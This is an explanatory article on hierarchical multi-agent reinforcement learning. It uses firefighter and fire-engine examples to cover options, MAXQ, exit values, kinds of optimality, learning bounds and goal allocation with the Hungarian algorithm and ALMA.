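# Hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning: goal allocation, sub-task policies and skill graphs

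## What does it mean to train a team of agents on two levels?

Hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a team of agents on two or more levels. An upper level assigns goals to the agents, and a lower level chooses actions to reach them. The agents may be robots in a warehouse or army units in a video game. The field combines the older fields of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several learners share one environment, and hierarchical reinforcement learning, which breaks a long task into shorter pieces.

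Suppose four firefighters start halfway between two burning buildings, one in the east of a town and one in the west. At every time step, each firefighter can move one square in any of four directions or spray water. This example simplifies a game that Iqbal, Costales and Sha (2022) built in *ALMA* to test a two-level method.

### One agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a problem by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state, the rewards and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

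A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of future rewards in which each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

If a lone firefighter earns a reward of 1 for putting out a fire and γ is 0.99, the reward is worth 0.91 at the start if the fire goes out on the tenth step, and 0.61 if it goes out on the fiftieth. The value function gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. The action-value function, or Q-function, gives the expected return from taking a given action in that state and following the policy afterwards.

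Most algorithms belong to one of two families. Value-based methods learn the Q-function and pick the action with the highest value. Q-learning, the best known of them, moves its estimate after every step towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here α is the learning rate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions that led to high returns more probable. Many also train a critic, a second network that estimates values to steady the updates.

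### Several agents and one reward

A cooperating team is usually modelled as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it as a model in which each agent has its own set of actions and its own observations, which show only part of the state. The next state and the team's single shared reward depend on the joint action, the combination of all agents' actions in the same step. An agent that cannot see everything, such as a firefighter in smoke, benefits from remembering what it has seen and done, so each agent's policy maps its own history of actions and observations to its next action. A solution is a set of such policies, one per agent.

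The partial view makes the problem far harder than an MDP. Suppose a firefighter has five actions and observes only whether flames are visible. Over three steps there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible observation histories, hence 5⁷ = 78,125 deterministic policies for one firefighter and about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ combinations for four. Practical algorithms do not search all of these combinations, but in the worst case the effort needed to solve a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP exactly still grows essentially doubly exponentially.

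Agents can be trained with more information than they will have in use. In a simulator, the learning algorithm can read the whole map and every firefighter's observations and actions. After training, each firefighter acts only on their own history. This arrangement, called centralised training with decentralised execution, is the most common one in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning. A fully centralised controller needs constant communication. Agents that learn independently from their own data need no communication, but they lose the extra information during training.

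Two flat methods, which learn a single level of policy from observations straight to actions, recur as points of comparison. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes QMIX, a value-based method in which each agent has a network that scores its own actions, and a mixing network combines the scores into one team value. The mixing weights cannot be negative, so a higher score for one agent never lowers the team value, and each agent can take its own best-scoring action.

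MAPPO applies proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient algorithm that keeps each update small, to a team. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021), agents of the same kind share one policy network, and a shared critic takes in information about the whole team. The team uses the critic only during training, so execution stays decentralised.

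Many papers test on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Rashid and colleagues present alongside QMIX. It consists of 14 battles from the video game StarCraft II, with up to 27 learning agents. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is within a circle around it, while the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. The main measure is the win rate. During training, the team normally receives a shaped reward, with points for damage, kills and victory.

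Flat methods do well on SMAC. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO matched or beat QMIX on most of its maps with the same amount of experience. On one map, where six units must hold a corridor against twenty-four, MAPPO's median win rate was 100% and QMIX's was 84%. A variant of MAPPO whose critic sees only local information did nearly as well, so even the centralised critic mattered little on these maps.

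High scores on SMAC may also overstate what a method has learned. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity, so they in effect followed a fixed script of moves. These matched ordinary policies on the easy maps, won a fair share of battles on several hard ones, and failed to win any battles on only four maps. The successor benchmark, *SMACv2*, randomises the team's composition and starting positions in each episode, which makes a memorised script useless. A hierarchical method that wins on the original maps may therefore not have learned to respond to a changing battle.

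### Where a single level struggles

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size. Four firefighters with five actions each have 5⁴ = 625 joint actions at every step, and eight have 390,625. QMIX never has to list them, but because its weights are non-negative, it cannot exactly represent a situation in which one agent's best action depends on what another does in the same step. For example, the reward at a jammed door might be 8 if two firefighters push together, 2 if neither pushes and 1 if only one does. Rashid and colleagues analyse a payoff table with these numbers, and QMIX misjudges some of the values but still finds the best pair of actions. In other problems, the same restriction can keep it from finding the best policy.

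A firefighter who learns independently treats the other three as part of the environment, but their policies change during training. Going east may have earned a high reward for a thousand episodes because a colleague always came along. Once the colleague's policy shifts towards the west, the same move in the same situation earns less, and the learned value is out of date. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it removes the convergence guarantee that Q-learning has with one agent. Even with correct values, the firefighters may fail to coordinate. If two of them do equally well at either building so long as they stay together, each one's scores for east and west are tied, and they may split up. How much this matters in practice varies, since independent learners often perform surprisingly well.

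A single team reward does not show which agents earned it. If three firefighters put out the east fire while the fourth wanders the streets, all four receive the same reward, and training reinforces the wandering along with the spraying. This is the multi-agent credit assignment problem. COMA, a non-hierarchical policy-gradient method, addresses it by estimating, for each agent, how much better the outcome was than if that agent alone had acted differently. In the SMAC experiments of Rashid and colleagues, COMA did clearly worse than QMIX and also worse than independent Q-learning, so addressing credit assignment explicitly did not make up for COMA's other weaknesses.

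### The two-level loop

A hierarchy splits decisions into two levels. In the firefighting game used by Iqbal and colleagues, an upper-level policy called the allocator assigns each firefighter to a fire every N steps. Between assignments, each firefighter acts only on its assigned fire. They set N to 5 in this game and to 3 in their StarCraft battles.

Suppose N is 5 and the east fire is the larger one. At step 0 the allocator receives the state of the whole town and sends firefighters 1, 2 and 3 east and firefighter 4 west. For the next five steps, firefighter 4's policy receives information about the west building but not the east fire, and chooses where to move and when to spray. All four firefighters can share one network, called a goal-conditioned policy, because it takes the goal (here, the name of a fire) as an input. The lower level earns reward for progress at the assigned building,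 and the allocator receives the whole team's reward over the five steps. At step 5 the east fire is nearly out, so the allocator leaves firefighter 1 there and sends 2 and 3 west.

The allocator chooses among 2⁴ = 16 assignments once every five steps, whereas a central flat controller would choose among 625 joint actions at every step. With n agents and m sub-tasks there are mⁿ possible assignments. That number is small here but reaches about 95 trillion for twenty agents and five fires, so with a large team part of the difficulty moves to the upper level.

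Credit assignment also becomes partly easier. Firefighter 4 works alone in the west, so progress there is due to firefighter 4, but the three in the east still share one reward. Changes in the policies of colleagues at the other fire no longer disrupt what a firefighter learns, though changes in the policies of colleagues at the same fire still do. This all depends on the two fires being separate enough to treat each as its own smaller decision problem, a sub-MDP. If sparks from the east building can set the west one alight, hiding the east from firefighter 4 removes information that firefighter 4 needs.

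### Options, and decisions that last several steps

The standard formal language for this loop comes from single-agent work. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) defines an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states where the option can start, π is the policy that runs while it lasts, and β gives the probability that it ends in each state. "Fight the west fire" becomes an option if a firefighter can start it whenever the west building is burning, follows the goal-conditioned policy for the west, and stops when the fire is out.

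The allocator in the example uses a cruder stopping rule, a clock that ends every option after N steps. Strictly speaking, this breaks the Markov property, because whether an option ends depends on how long it has been running as well as on the state. Stopping with a constant probability of 1/N at each step keeps the property and gives the same average duration. But a shared clock is convenient for teams because all four assignments end together and the allocator can replace them in one decision.

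Seen from above, one decision now lasts several steps. A process of this kind is a semi-Markov decision process: choosing option o in state s leads to a new state s′ after a duration τ, and the reward for the choice is the discounted sum of everything earned on the way,

$$r(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}\Big].$$

If the team earns 1 at each of five steps and γ is 0.99, the allocator records a reward of about 4.90 for the decision and multiplies the value of the state that follows by 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. Algorithms such as Q-learning can then treat options like single actions, and they keep their convergence guarantees if the set of options is fixed. At five steps per decision, a 100-step episode contains only 20 upper-level decisions, so the allocator has fewer decisions to consider when it learns which ones led to a good or bad result.

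The shorter chain makes the team less flexible, because a fixed set of options may exclude the best possible policy, which single actions can always express. A firefighter on the way west who passes a small flame at the east building will not stop to spray it, even if two seconds of water would have saved the roof. A larger N makes decisions less frequent and reduces the computation they need, but it also makes the team slower to react when a fire flares up. Klissarov and colleagues describe hierarchy as a trade-off in which an agent usually gives up some final performance to learn from less experience.

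### What a designer has to settle

A central allocator can consider both fires at once when it assigns goals, but it needs information from every firefighter and a channel for sending out new goals every N steps, so execution is no longer fully decentralised. If each firefighter instead picks a fire from their own observations, they don't need the channel, but the coordination problem recurs in the choice of goals, and all four may run to the east fire.

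In the firefighting game, the designers supply the sub-tasks and a separate reward for each building. Other methods discover sub-tasks from experience or derive them from a formal description of the whole task. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovery can take more samples and computation than solving the problem with a flat agent, and is then worthwhile only if the agent reuses the sub-tasks or can draw on existing data.

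The order of training also matters. If the firefighters learn to put out fires before the allocator starts learning, the allocator faces a stable problem, but the firefighters never practise in the situations its assignments will create. Training both at once avoids that gap but makes the allocator's problem non-stationary, because the same assignment has different results as the firefighters improve. Sending two people east fails early on because neither can aim a hose, but succeeds later in training.

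*Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a single agent can provably learn both levels in parallel. The main condition is that as a sub-task policy approaches the best policy for its local reward, the states in which it ends and the reward it collects on the way must also approach those of the best policy. Where that holds, and the task consists of reaching goals with rare rewards, the paper's upper bound on the number of training episodes is lower than the bound for the comparable flat algorithm by a factor equal to the number of upper-level states. The proof covers only one agent with known sub-tasks that share the same dynamics, so it does not apply to four firefighters who are all learning at the same time.

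## What is a sub-task, and when can it be solved on its own?

Putting out the west fire is a sub-task, a part of the team's task with its own success condition. To train firefighter 4 on it separately, a designer has to write it as a smaller decision problem, called a sub-MDP, with its own states, actions and rewards. The solution is the policy that gets the most reward in the sub-MDP. Splitting the task helps only if good solutions to the sub-tasks combine into a good solution to the whole task, which depends largely on what happens where one sub-task ends and the next begins.

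### A block of states and its exits

Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, divide the states of an MDP into blocks that do not overlap. A room in a building is a natural block, with each square of the floor as a state. The exit states of a block are the states outside it that an agent can reach in one step from inside:

$$E_i = \{\, e \notin S_i : P(e \mid s,a) > 0 \ \text{for some } s \in S_i \text{ and some action } a \,\}$$

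In the room example, the exit states are the squares just beyond each door. The sub-MDP keeps the original actions, transition probabilities and rewards inside the block, and it ends when the agent reaches an exit state. Control then returns to the upper level.

Many blocks are copies of one another. Wen and colleagues call two sub-MDPs equivalent if their states can be matched one to one, internal states with internal states and exit states with exit states, so that all transition probabilities and rewards stay the same. Ten offices with the same floor plan and rewards are equivalent, so an agent that has learned to cross one can cross all ten.

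The saving is in regret, the total return an agent loses during training compared with one that acts optimally from the start. For a standard algorithm that ignores the blocks, the upper bound on regret is proportional to |S|, the number of states. If the same algorithm knows the blocks from the start, M√K replaces |S|, where M is the size of the largest sub-MDP (exit states included) and K is the number of distinct kinds of sub-MDP. In a building with 100 rooms of 25 squares, four exits per room and only four floor plans, |S| is 2,500, M is 29 and M√K is 58, so the bound falls by a factor of about 43.

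This result assumes that the agent knows in advance what the blocks are and which are equivalent. Jonsson and colleagues point out that the algorithm behind the bound does not learn a hierarchical policy. The gain comes from pooling experience across identical rooms, and a planner that chooses single actions gets the full benefit.

The method in *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Chua, Lei and Lee, 2021) does not need this advance knowledge. The agent practises on several tasks that share the interiors of the blocks but differ at the exits, for example four rooms whose gates are open in some tasks and shut in others. It finds the exits by looking for places where the same action has different results in different tasks. For one family of tasks, an agent that uses the recovered blocks has regret of order √(H²N) over N episodes of H steps, while an agent without them does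 worse by a factor of at least 2^(H/2) in the worst case. The guarantee holds only if the practice tasks together reveal every exit.

### MAXQ

MAXQ nests sub-tasks inside one another like the subroutines of a program. The programmer gives each sub-task a termination condition and a local reward, and the agent learns the policy (Dietterich, 2000, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*). An option in its simplest form already contains a finished policy, which can be hard to write by hand. *Hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mahadevan and Makar, 2006) extends MAXQ to teams and lists five components of a sub-task: the state variables that matter for it, the states where it can start, the states where it ends, the actions or smaller sub-tasks available to it, and a reward function.

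The value of the whole task then splits along the same lines. If sub-task i is running in state s and its policy calls a smaller sub-task or action a, the action-value is

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

V(a,s) is the expected reward while a runs. C(i,s,a), the completion function, is the expected discounted reward for finishing i after a ends. If a is a sub-task, V(a,s) splits again in the same way, until only single actions and their immediate rewards are left. Adding up the pieces gives the value of the whole task.

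Each sub-task can leave out whatever does not affect it. A robot carrying rubbish to a dump does not need to know how full the other bins are, so the values for "go to the dump" need no entries for them. Dietterich calls this state abstraction, and it seems to account for much of the gain in learning speed. His algorithm learned much faster than flat Q-learning when it used state abstraction, but without it the algorithm did no better than an earlier hierarchical method, and sometimes did worse. He proves that the algorithm converges with probability 1, but the kind of optimum it reaches can be worse than the best plan.

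### Two doors and three kinds of optimality

Suppose firefighter 4 is in a room with two doors. The near door is 3 steps away, and the fire is 8 steps from that door. The far door is 5 steps away, and the fire is 4 steps from it. Every step gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. The hierarchy has a root task with two sub-tasks, "leave the room" and "walk to the fire". "Leave the room" ends at either door.

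Within "leave the room", a first step towards the near door has V = −1 and C = −2, which total −3, while a first step towards the far door has V = −1 and C = −4, which total −5. The sub-task's policy therefore takes the near door, and the whole trip takes 3 + 8 = 11 steps. The best plan uses the far door and takes 5 + 4 = 9 steps. The 8 and 4 steps that remain after leaving the room appear only in the root's completion function, which the sub-task's policy doesn't use to choose a door.

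The 11-step plan is recursively optimal, which means that each sub-task's policy is the best one for its own local reward, given the policies of the sub-tasks it calls. A hierarchically optimal plan is the best of all the plans that the hierarchy permits, and here it takes 9 steps. A flat-optimal plan is the best of all plans whatsoever. In this room it also takes 9 steps, but the two can differ if the hierarchy rules out something useful. Add a window that takes 4 steps to reach and climb through, with 3 more to the fire, and suppose the programmer left climbing off the list of actions for "leave the room":

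| Kind of optimality | Best among | Route | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | policies for each sub-task, judged by its local reward | near door | 11 |
| Hierarchical | all plans the hierarchy permits | far door | 9 |
| Flat | all plans | window | 7 |

Dietterich remarks that nobody had noticed this problem with recursive optimality because earlier work used sub-tasks with a single terminal state, where it cannot arise. The loss from recursive optimality can be small. In *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006) trained a simulated taxi on a 6-by-6 grid with two waiting passengers. The recursively optimal version was only slightly worse than the hierarchically optimal one. It drove generous passengers to remote places too often, because the sub-task counted the fare but not the long trip back.

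### Exit values

Adding an exit value to the local reward fixes this. The exit value is the return the agent can expect after leaving through a given exit. The near door then scores −3 − 8 = −11 and the far door −5 − 4 = −9, so the sub-task's policy takes the far door. The exit values don't have to be exact, because the policy chooses correctly whenever the far door's value exceeds the near door's by more than 2.

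In MAXQ the programmer can write in these exit values by hand, but has to guess how good each ending is. Learning them is harder than learning the other parts, because an exit value depends on everything that happens after the sub-task. For a taxi driver choosing the next turn, it would include the fares of all future passengers. Instead of learning exit values directly, Marthi and colleagues' algorithm learns the probability of each exit, given what the agent does inside the sub-task. It then combines these probabilities with the value function of the parent task, which already covers what comes next. If only one exit state is possible, the exit value is the same whatever the agent does, and the algorithm can ignore it. Driving to a fixed address is such a case unless the state includes the fuel level, because the taxi can then arrive with different amounts of fuel.

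Wen and colleagues instead solve each sub-MDP several times, once for each of a list of possible exit values, and let the upper level choose among the resulting options. If the agent's policy always determines which exit it reaches, one option per exit is enough, with no loss in solution quality. For example, "leave the room" becomes two options, "leave by the near door" and "leave by the far door", and the upper level compares 3 + 8 with 5 + 4. If chance affects the exit, the list may have to cover many combinations of values. With values between 0 and 20 and a precision of 1, two exits need up to 400 combinations and six exits up to 64 million. Wen and colleagues expect the method to be efficient when each block has about three exits or fewer.

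In some problems, sub-task policies can be solved separately and combined without repair. Junges and Spaan (2022), in *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models*, consider only MDPs in which the best policy for each sub-MDP alone is also part of the best policy for the whole, a condition they admit is restrictive. It fits tasks such as sending a series of messages over an unreliable channel, where each transmission ends in the same way and only the time it takes can differ. Because the sub-MDPs are separable, the method can analyse many similar ones together and pass the remaining uncertainty to the level above as an interval. In their small example, the exact expected time is about 12.3. Analysing all the sub-MDPs at once gives a range of 7.68 to 18.75, and splitting them into two groups narrows it to 10.12 to 14.25.

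### A teammate at the far door

If a teammate dragging a hose blocks the far door for 3 steps when firefighter 4 arrives, the far route takes 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 steps. The near route still takes 11, so the near door is now the better choice. The exit values have not changed, since the fire is still 8 steps from the near door and 4 from the far one. A sub-task policy trained with those values in an empty building takes the far door and loses a step, while the policy that ignored exit values takes the near door and happens to be right.

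The change is inside the room, in the transition probabilities of the sub-MDP itself. Let G be the sub-team working on a sub-task (here, firefighter 4 alone) and −G everyone else. From the sub-team's point of view, the probability of reaching state s′ is an average over what the others do:

$$P_G(s' \mid s, a_G) = \sum_{a_{-G}} \pi_{-G}(a_{-G} \mid s)\; P(s' \mid s, a_G, a_{-G})$$

P_G depends on the other agents' policy, π₋G. If the teammate learns to use a different door, P_G changes, and the best policy for firefighter 4 may change too. Independent learners face the same non-stationarity, and splitting the task into rooms does not remove it. A sub-team's sub-MDP is well defined only if the other agents are fixed, idle or independent.

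If the teammates outside the sub-team have fixed policies, P_G is a single unchanging function. The state must then include whatever those teammates' actions depend on, such as the position of the teammate with the hose. Otherwise the same observation leads to different results, and the Markov property fails. Idle teammates are the simplest fixed case, and some methods that derive sub-tasks from a written specification assume this. The drawback is that the sub-team trains while its teammates are idle but later has to work while they are active.

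If the other agents are independent of a sub-task, their actions do not affect the part of the state that it concerns. Their action probabilities then sum to 1 and drop out of the formula for the sub-task's transitions, so the other agents can keep learning without disturbing it. ALMA (Iqbal et al.) relies on a condition of this kind. Fighting two fires at opposite ends of a town nearly meets it, but the condition fails when two firefighters need the same doorway.

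### Coordinating only at chosen sub-tasks

Sub-tasks are rarely completely independent, but teammates may matter for only a few decisions. In the method of Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, all agents have the same hierarchy of sub-tasks, and the designer marks some of these, usually the ones at the top, as cooperative. At a cooperative sub-task, an agent's completion function also depends on which sub-tasks its teammates are working on. In the other sub-tasks, the agent learns as if it were alone.

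In one example, two robots collect rubbish from two bins and take it to a dump. Only the root task is cooperative, so a robot learns the value of emptying bin 1 while the other empties bin 2, but it does not learn how to react when the other follows a wall. When a robot finishes a sub-task, it chooses a new one without interrupting the other, so the robots don't have to choose sub-tasks at the same time. After training, each robot served one bin, and together they finished in far fewer steps than a single robot.

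In a harder test, four automated vehicles carried parts and finished assemblies between a warehouse and four workstations. A flat learner would face about a billion states, while the sub-task of driving to a given place needs only 100 values. Vehicles that learned selfishly improved slightly faster at first than vehicles with a cooperative root task, but levelled off at a lower throughput. Several selfish vehicles would choose the same job, and the later ones had to wait because each station could hold only a few parts. The cooperative vehicles also beat three dispatching rules used in industry, such as sending a vehicle to the nearest station. In a separate run with one vehicle, flat Q-learning reached a throughput of 0.07 after 70,000 simulated seconds, against 2.6 for the hierarchical learner. That gap reflects everything the designer put into the hierarchy, including the choice of which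 variables each sub-task could ignore.

Also marking the driving sub-tasks as cooperative made learning considerably slower and did not improve final performance. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues attribute this partly to the one-way routes, which left the vehicles little to coordinate while driving.

The blocked door shows what can go wrong if the designer marks too few. For agent j at a cooperative sub-task, the action-value is

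$$Q^j(i,s,a^{-j},a^j) = V^j(a^j,s) + C^j(i,s,a^{-j},a^j)$$

where a^{-j} stands for the teammates' current sub-tasks. These appear in C, the reward after a^j ends, but not in V, the reward while it runs. The 3-step wait occurs during "leave by the far door", so it is part of V. If a teammate blocks the door in half of the training episodes, V settles at the average of −5 and −8, which is −6.5. The far door then scores −10.5 against −11 for the near one, and firefighter 4 always takes it, even when the teammate's current sub-task would have given the blockage away. The average trip takes 10.5 steps, whereas a firefighter who chose the door according to the teammate's sub-task would need only 10. To learn this, the designer would have to mark "leave by the far door" as cooperative too. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues acknowledge the general problem: the learned policy is not optimal if agents need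 to coordinate at a sub-task that the designer did not mark.

Each agent also stores only its own local state and infers roughly where the others are from the names of their sub-tasks, which generally reduces performance somewhat. The basic method assumes that agents can announce their sub-tasks without penalty or delay. In an extended version, an agent first decides whether to ask its teammates for their sub-tasks. Asking carries a penalty, and the agent learns when the answer is worth it.

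### Learning both levels at once

Exit states also play the central part in the conditions under which, as Jonsson and colleagues proved, a single agent can learn both levels in parallel. Let P^π(·|s) be the probability distribution over the states in which a sub-task ends if it starts in s and follows policy π, let V^π be the value of π under the local reward, and let π* be the best policy for that reward. The main condition can then be written as

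$$\big\| P^{\pi}(\cdot \mid s) - P^{\pi^*}(\cdot \mid s) \big\|_1 \;\le\; 2\,\big| V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi^*}(s) \big|$$

The left-hand side sums the differences in probability over all end states. Another condition requires that the reward collected for the overall task also differ by no more than the local values do.

Jonsson and colleagues show how easily this condition fails. Suppose a sub-task has two exits with local rewards of 1 and 0.99. A policy that always reaches the second exit is within 0.01 of the best, so the condition allows the two policies' end-state distributions to differ by at most 0.02. They differ by 2, the maximum, because the policies never end in the same place. Similarly, if two doors are nearly equal under the local reward, a firefighter can switch between them late in training with almost no loss of local reward, while the rest of the route changes from 8 steps to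 4 or back. The condition can also fail with a single exit, if a policy that has missed its chance to reach the exit then moves away from it.

Where the conditions hold, the algorithm needs a number of episodes of order at most

$$\frac{S A\, H_u^4 H_l^6}{\varepsilon^2}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here S is the number of states within a sub-task, A the number of actions, H_u the number of upper-level decisions in an episode, H_l the number of steps per sub-task and ε the permitted error. The number of upper-level states, such as rooms, does not appear. The bound for the comparable flat algorithm does contain it, but has H_l⁴ instead of H_l⁶, so the hierarchical bound is lower only if there are more than H_l² upper-level states. With sub-tasks of 10 steps, that means more than 100 rooms.

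A larger building usually takes more decisions to cross, so the number of episodes needed still grows indirectly with its size. The experiments used three random seeds and square grids of up to 18 by 18 small rooms. The number of episodes before the hierarchical algorithm could certify its policy grew with the square root of the number of rooms, in line with the length of the route. On small grids the flat algorithm certified its policy sooner, although the hierarchical one reached a good policy in fewer episodes.

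Jonsson and colleagues report that in every example they know of that satisfies the conditions, the best policy for each sub-task is certain to end in a single state. They leave open whether parallel learning is also efficient for a wider class.

### The cost of committing to a sub-task

Even after training, the agent also loses time if it always finishes a sub-task before choosing another. Suppose the teammate blocks the far door for 10 steps and firefighter 4 notices after the first step. Carrying on takes 5 + 10 + 4 = 19 steps. Turning back takes at most 13: one step out, one back, 3 to the near door and 8 to the fire.

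Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, split this loss into two parts. Execution loss arises because a trained agent sticks to its sub-task when it could choose again at every step. Policy loss arises because training prepared the upper level for long commitments, so its choices are not the best ones for an agent that is free to change its mind. In a small grid with a reward of −1 per step, they calculate the expected return for each combination:

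| | Acts by finishing each sub-task | Acts by choosing again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to finish each sub-task | −12 | −11 |
| Trained to choose again at every step | −14 | −8 |

An agent trained to commit to each sub-task gets a return of −12. If it can choose again at every step, it takes one step fewer and gets −11. An agent trained to choose again at every step takes three fewer still and gets −8, but it gets the worst return, −14, if it then has to commit. Liu and Jing prove that choosing again at every step never does worse than committing, provided the upper-level policy is optimal for the way it was trained and the hierarchy either has only two levels or satisfies a compatibility condition. They give a counterexample for deeper hierarchies that don't satisfy the condition.

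Committing to sub-tasks is still useful during training, because it takes the agent to places it would rarely reach one step at a time. In a four-room grid with random slips, agents that chose again at every step from the start of training learned poorly. The best results came from collecting experience with full commitment while computing the learning targets as if the agent could choose again at every step. With four options and a slip probability of one third, agents trained this way needed 16.5 steps on average, against 41.8 for conventionally trained agents, though the conventional figure varied widely between runs. Both groups could choose again at every step in the test. In four simulated robot tasks, changing only the behaviour after training raised the success rate from 49% to 72% in one task and by two to three percentage points in the others.

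These results, like the proof of Jonsson and colleagues, are for a single agent. Liu and Jing improve one policy in the hierarchy while all the others stay fixed, in an environment whose rules do not change. In a team, the rules each agent faces change whenever a teammate learns. Liu and Jing's remedy would also require a central allocator to communicate with every agent at every step, whereas Ghavamzadeh and colleagues see the infrequent communication that long sub-tasks allow as an advantage of their hierarchy.

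## How are agents assigned to goals?

Four firefighters can be assigned to two fires in only 16 ways, few enough to check every one. Ten firefighters can be assigned to five fires in 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 ways, and the allocator may have to choose again every few steps. The difficulty depends less on the number of allocations than on what information the allocator has. If each goal needs one agent and the travel times are known, the Hungarian algorithm, from the 1950s, finds the best allocation almost instantly. Learning is useful when agents have to work together on a sub-task, or when nobody knows beforehand how well each agent will do.

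### One agent per goal

Suppose fire engines A and B have to reach fires X and Y. Engine A is 1 minute from X and 2 minutes from Y. Engine B is 2 minutes from X and 9 minutes from Y. A greedy rule picks the shortest trip first and sends A to X. B must then go to Y, and the two trips take 1 + 9 = 10 minutes. Sending A to Y and B to X takes 2 + 2 = 4 minutes. The greedy rule makes A's trip one minute shorter but B's trip seven minutes longer, because it assigns A without accounting for the trip left for B.

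With n engines and n fires there are n! ways to pair them, about 3 × 10⁶⁴ for fifty of each. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best pairing without listing them. It starts from a table of costs:

| | Fire X | Fire Y |
|---|---|---|
| Engine A | 1 | 2 |
| Engine B | 2 | 9 |

Subtracting a number from every entry in a row or column lowers the cost of every complete pairing by that number, so the best pairing stays the best. The algorithm first subtracts the smallest entry in each row, 1 for A and 2 for B. Row A becomes 0 and 1, and row B becomes 0 and 7. Both engines now have their only zero at X, so they cannot both take a zero. Subtracting 1 from column Y turns row A into 0 and 0, and row B into 0 and 6. A can now take the zero at Y and B the zero at X. No entry is negative, so no pairing can have a lower cost. The cost is the sum of the subtracted numbers,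 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Larger tables may need several more rounds before the zeros allow a complete pairing.

The result is exact, and the work grows only with the cube of n, as *Feasibility Ceilings Before Learning* (2026) notes for drones that must take up positions with the least total travel. Fifty engines need on the order of 125,000 elementary steps. The method also easily handles unequal numbers of agents and goals. The navigation system in *Systematic Multi-Agent Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives each robot a private "stop" column in the table, so a valid assignment always exists, and a robot assigned to its stop column stays where it is.

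If a task is finished only when every agent has arrived, the allocator should minimize the time of the last arrival, called the makespan, rather than the total travel time. Suppose fire engine A is 1 minute from fire X and 4 from fire Y, and engine B is 4 minutes from X and 6 from Y. Sending A to X and B to Y takes 7 minutes in total, but the last engine arrives after 6. Sending A to Y and B to X takes 8 minutes in total, but both engines arrive after 4. When each agent gets one goal, fast and exact algorithms exist for minimizing either the total or the makespan. If an agent can visit several goals in turn, the allocator also has to consider routes, and the problem becomes much harder for large teams.

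The assignment can also be poor if the costs in the table are inaccurate. In *Alternating Target-Path Planning for Scalable Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), the costs are shortest-path distances, which ignore collisions between agents. The method therefore alternates between assigning targets and planning paths, and reruns the Hungarian algorithm only for the small group of agents that the path planner identifies as a bottleneck.

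### Several agents per sub-task

A separate score for each agent and goal is not enough when agents have to work together, because the value of each assignment depends on the others. For example, a third firefighter may be essential at a fire that two cannot contain, but add nothing at one that two can. The allocator therefore has to compare whole divisions of the team. Iqbal and colleagues class this as a set-partitioning problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their method, ALMA (allocator-actor multi-agent architecture), starts with no information about how good each agent is at each sub-task, and learns both the allocation and the sub-task policies from experience.

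The upper level learns Q(s, b), the value of allocation b in state s. Q-learning needs the best allocation at every decision, both to act and to compute its learning target. In the largest StarCraft battles that Iqbal and colleagues used, with eight units and three enemy armies, that would mean comparing 3⁸ = 6,561 allocations each time. ALMA instead trains a second network, called the proposal distribution, to generate promising ones. It draws 32 allocations from this network, computes Q for each and takes the one with the highest value, b\*. Training makes the proposal network more likely to generate b\* in future by minimising

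$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log f(b^*\mid s;\phi) - \lambda\, H\big(f(\cdot\mid s;\phi)\big)$$

Here f is the probability that the network, with weights φ, proposes an allocation. H is the entropy of f, which is high when the network spreads its proposals widely, and λ is a small weight (0.01) on the entropy term, which keeps the network from settling on one allocation too soon. The network may still never propose a good allocation. To make this less likely, ALMA sometimes acts on a single draw from the proposal network during training and sometimes reassigns individual agents at random, doing both less often as training goes on.

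The proposal network assigns agents one after another, so that later assignments can take account of earlier ones. It first turns the state of each agent a into a vector h_a, and the state of each sub-task i into a vector g_i, called an embedding. The dot product of the two vectors is the agent's score for that sub-task, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Once the network has drawn a sub-task for the agent, it updates that sub-task's embedding with another small network, f^u:

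$$g_i' = g_i + f^u(g_i, h_a)$$

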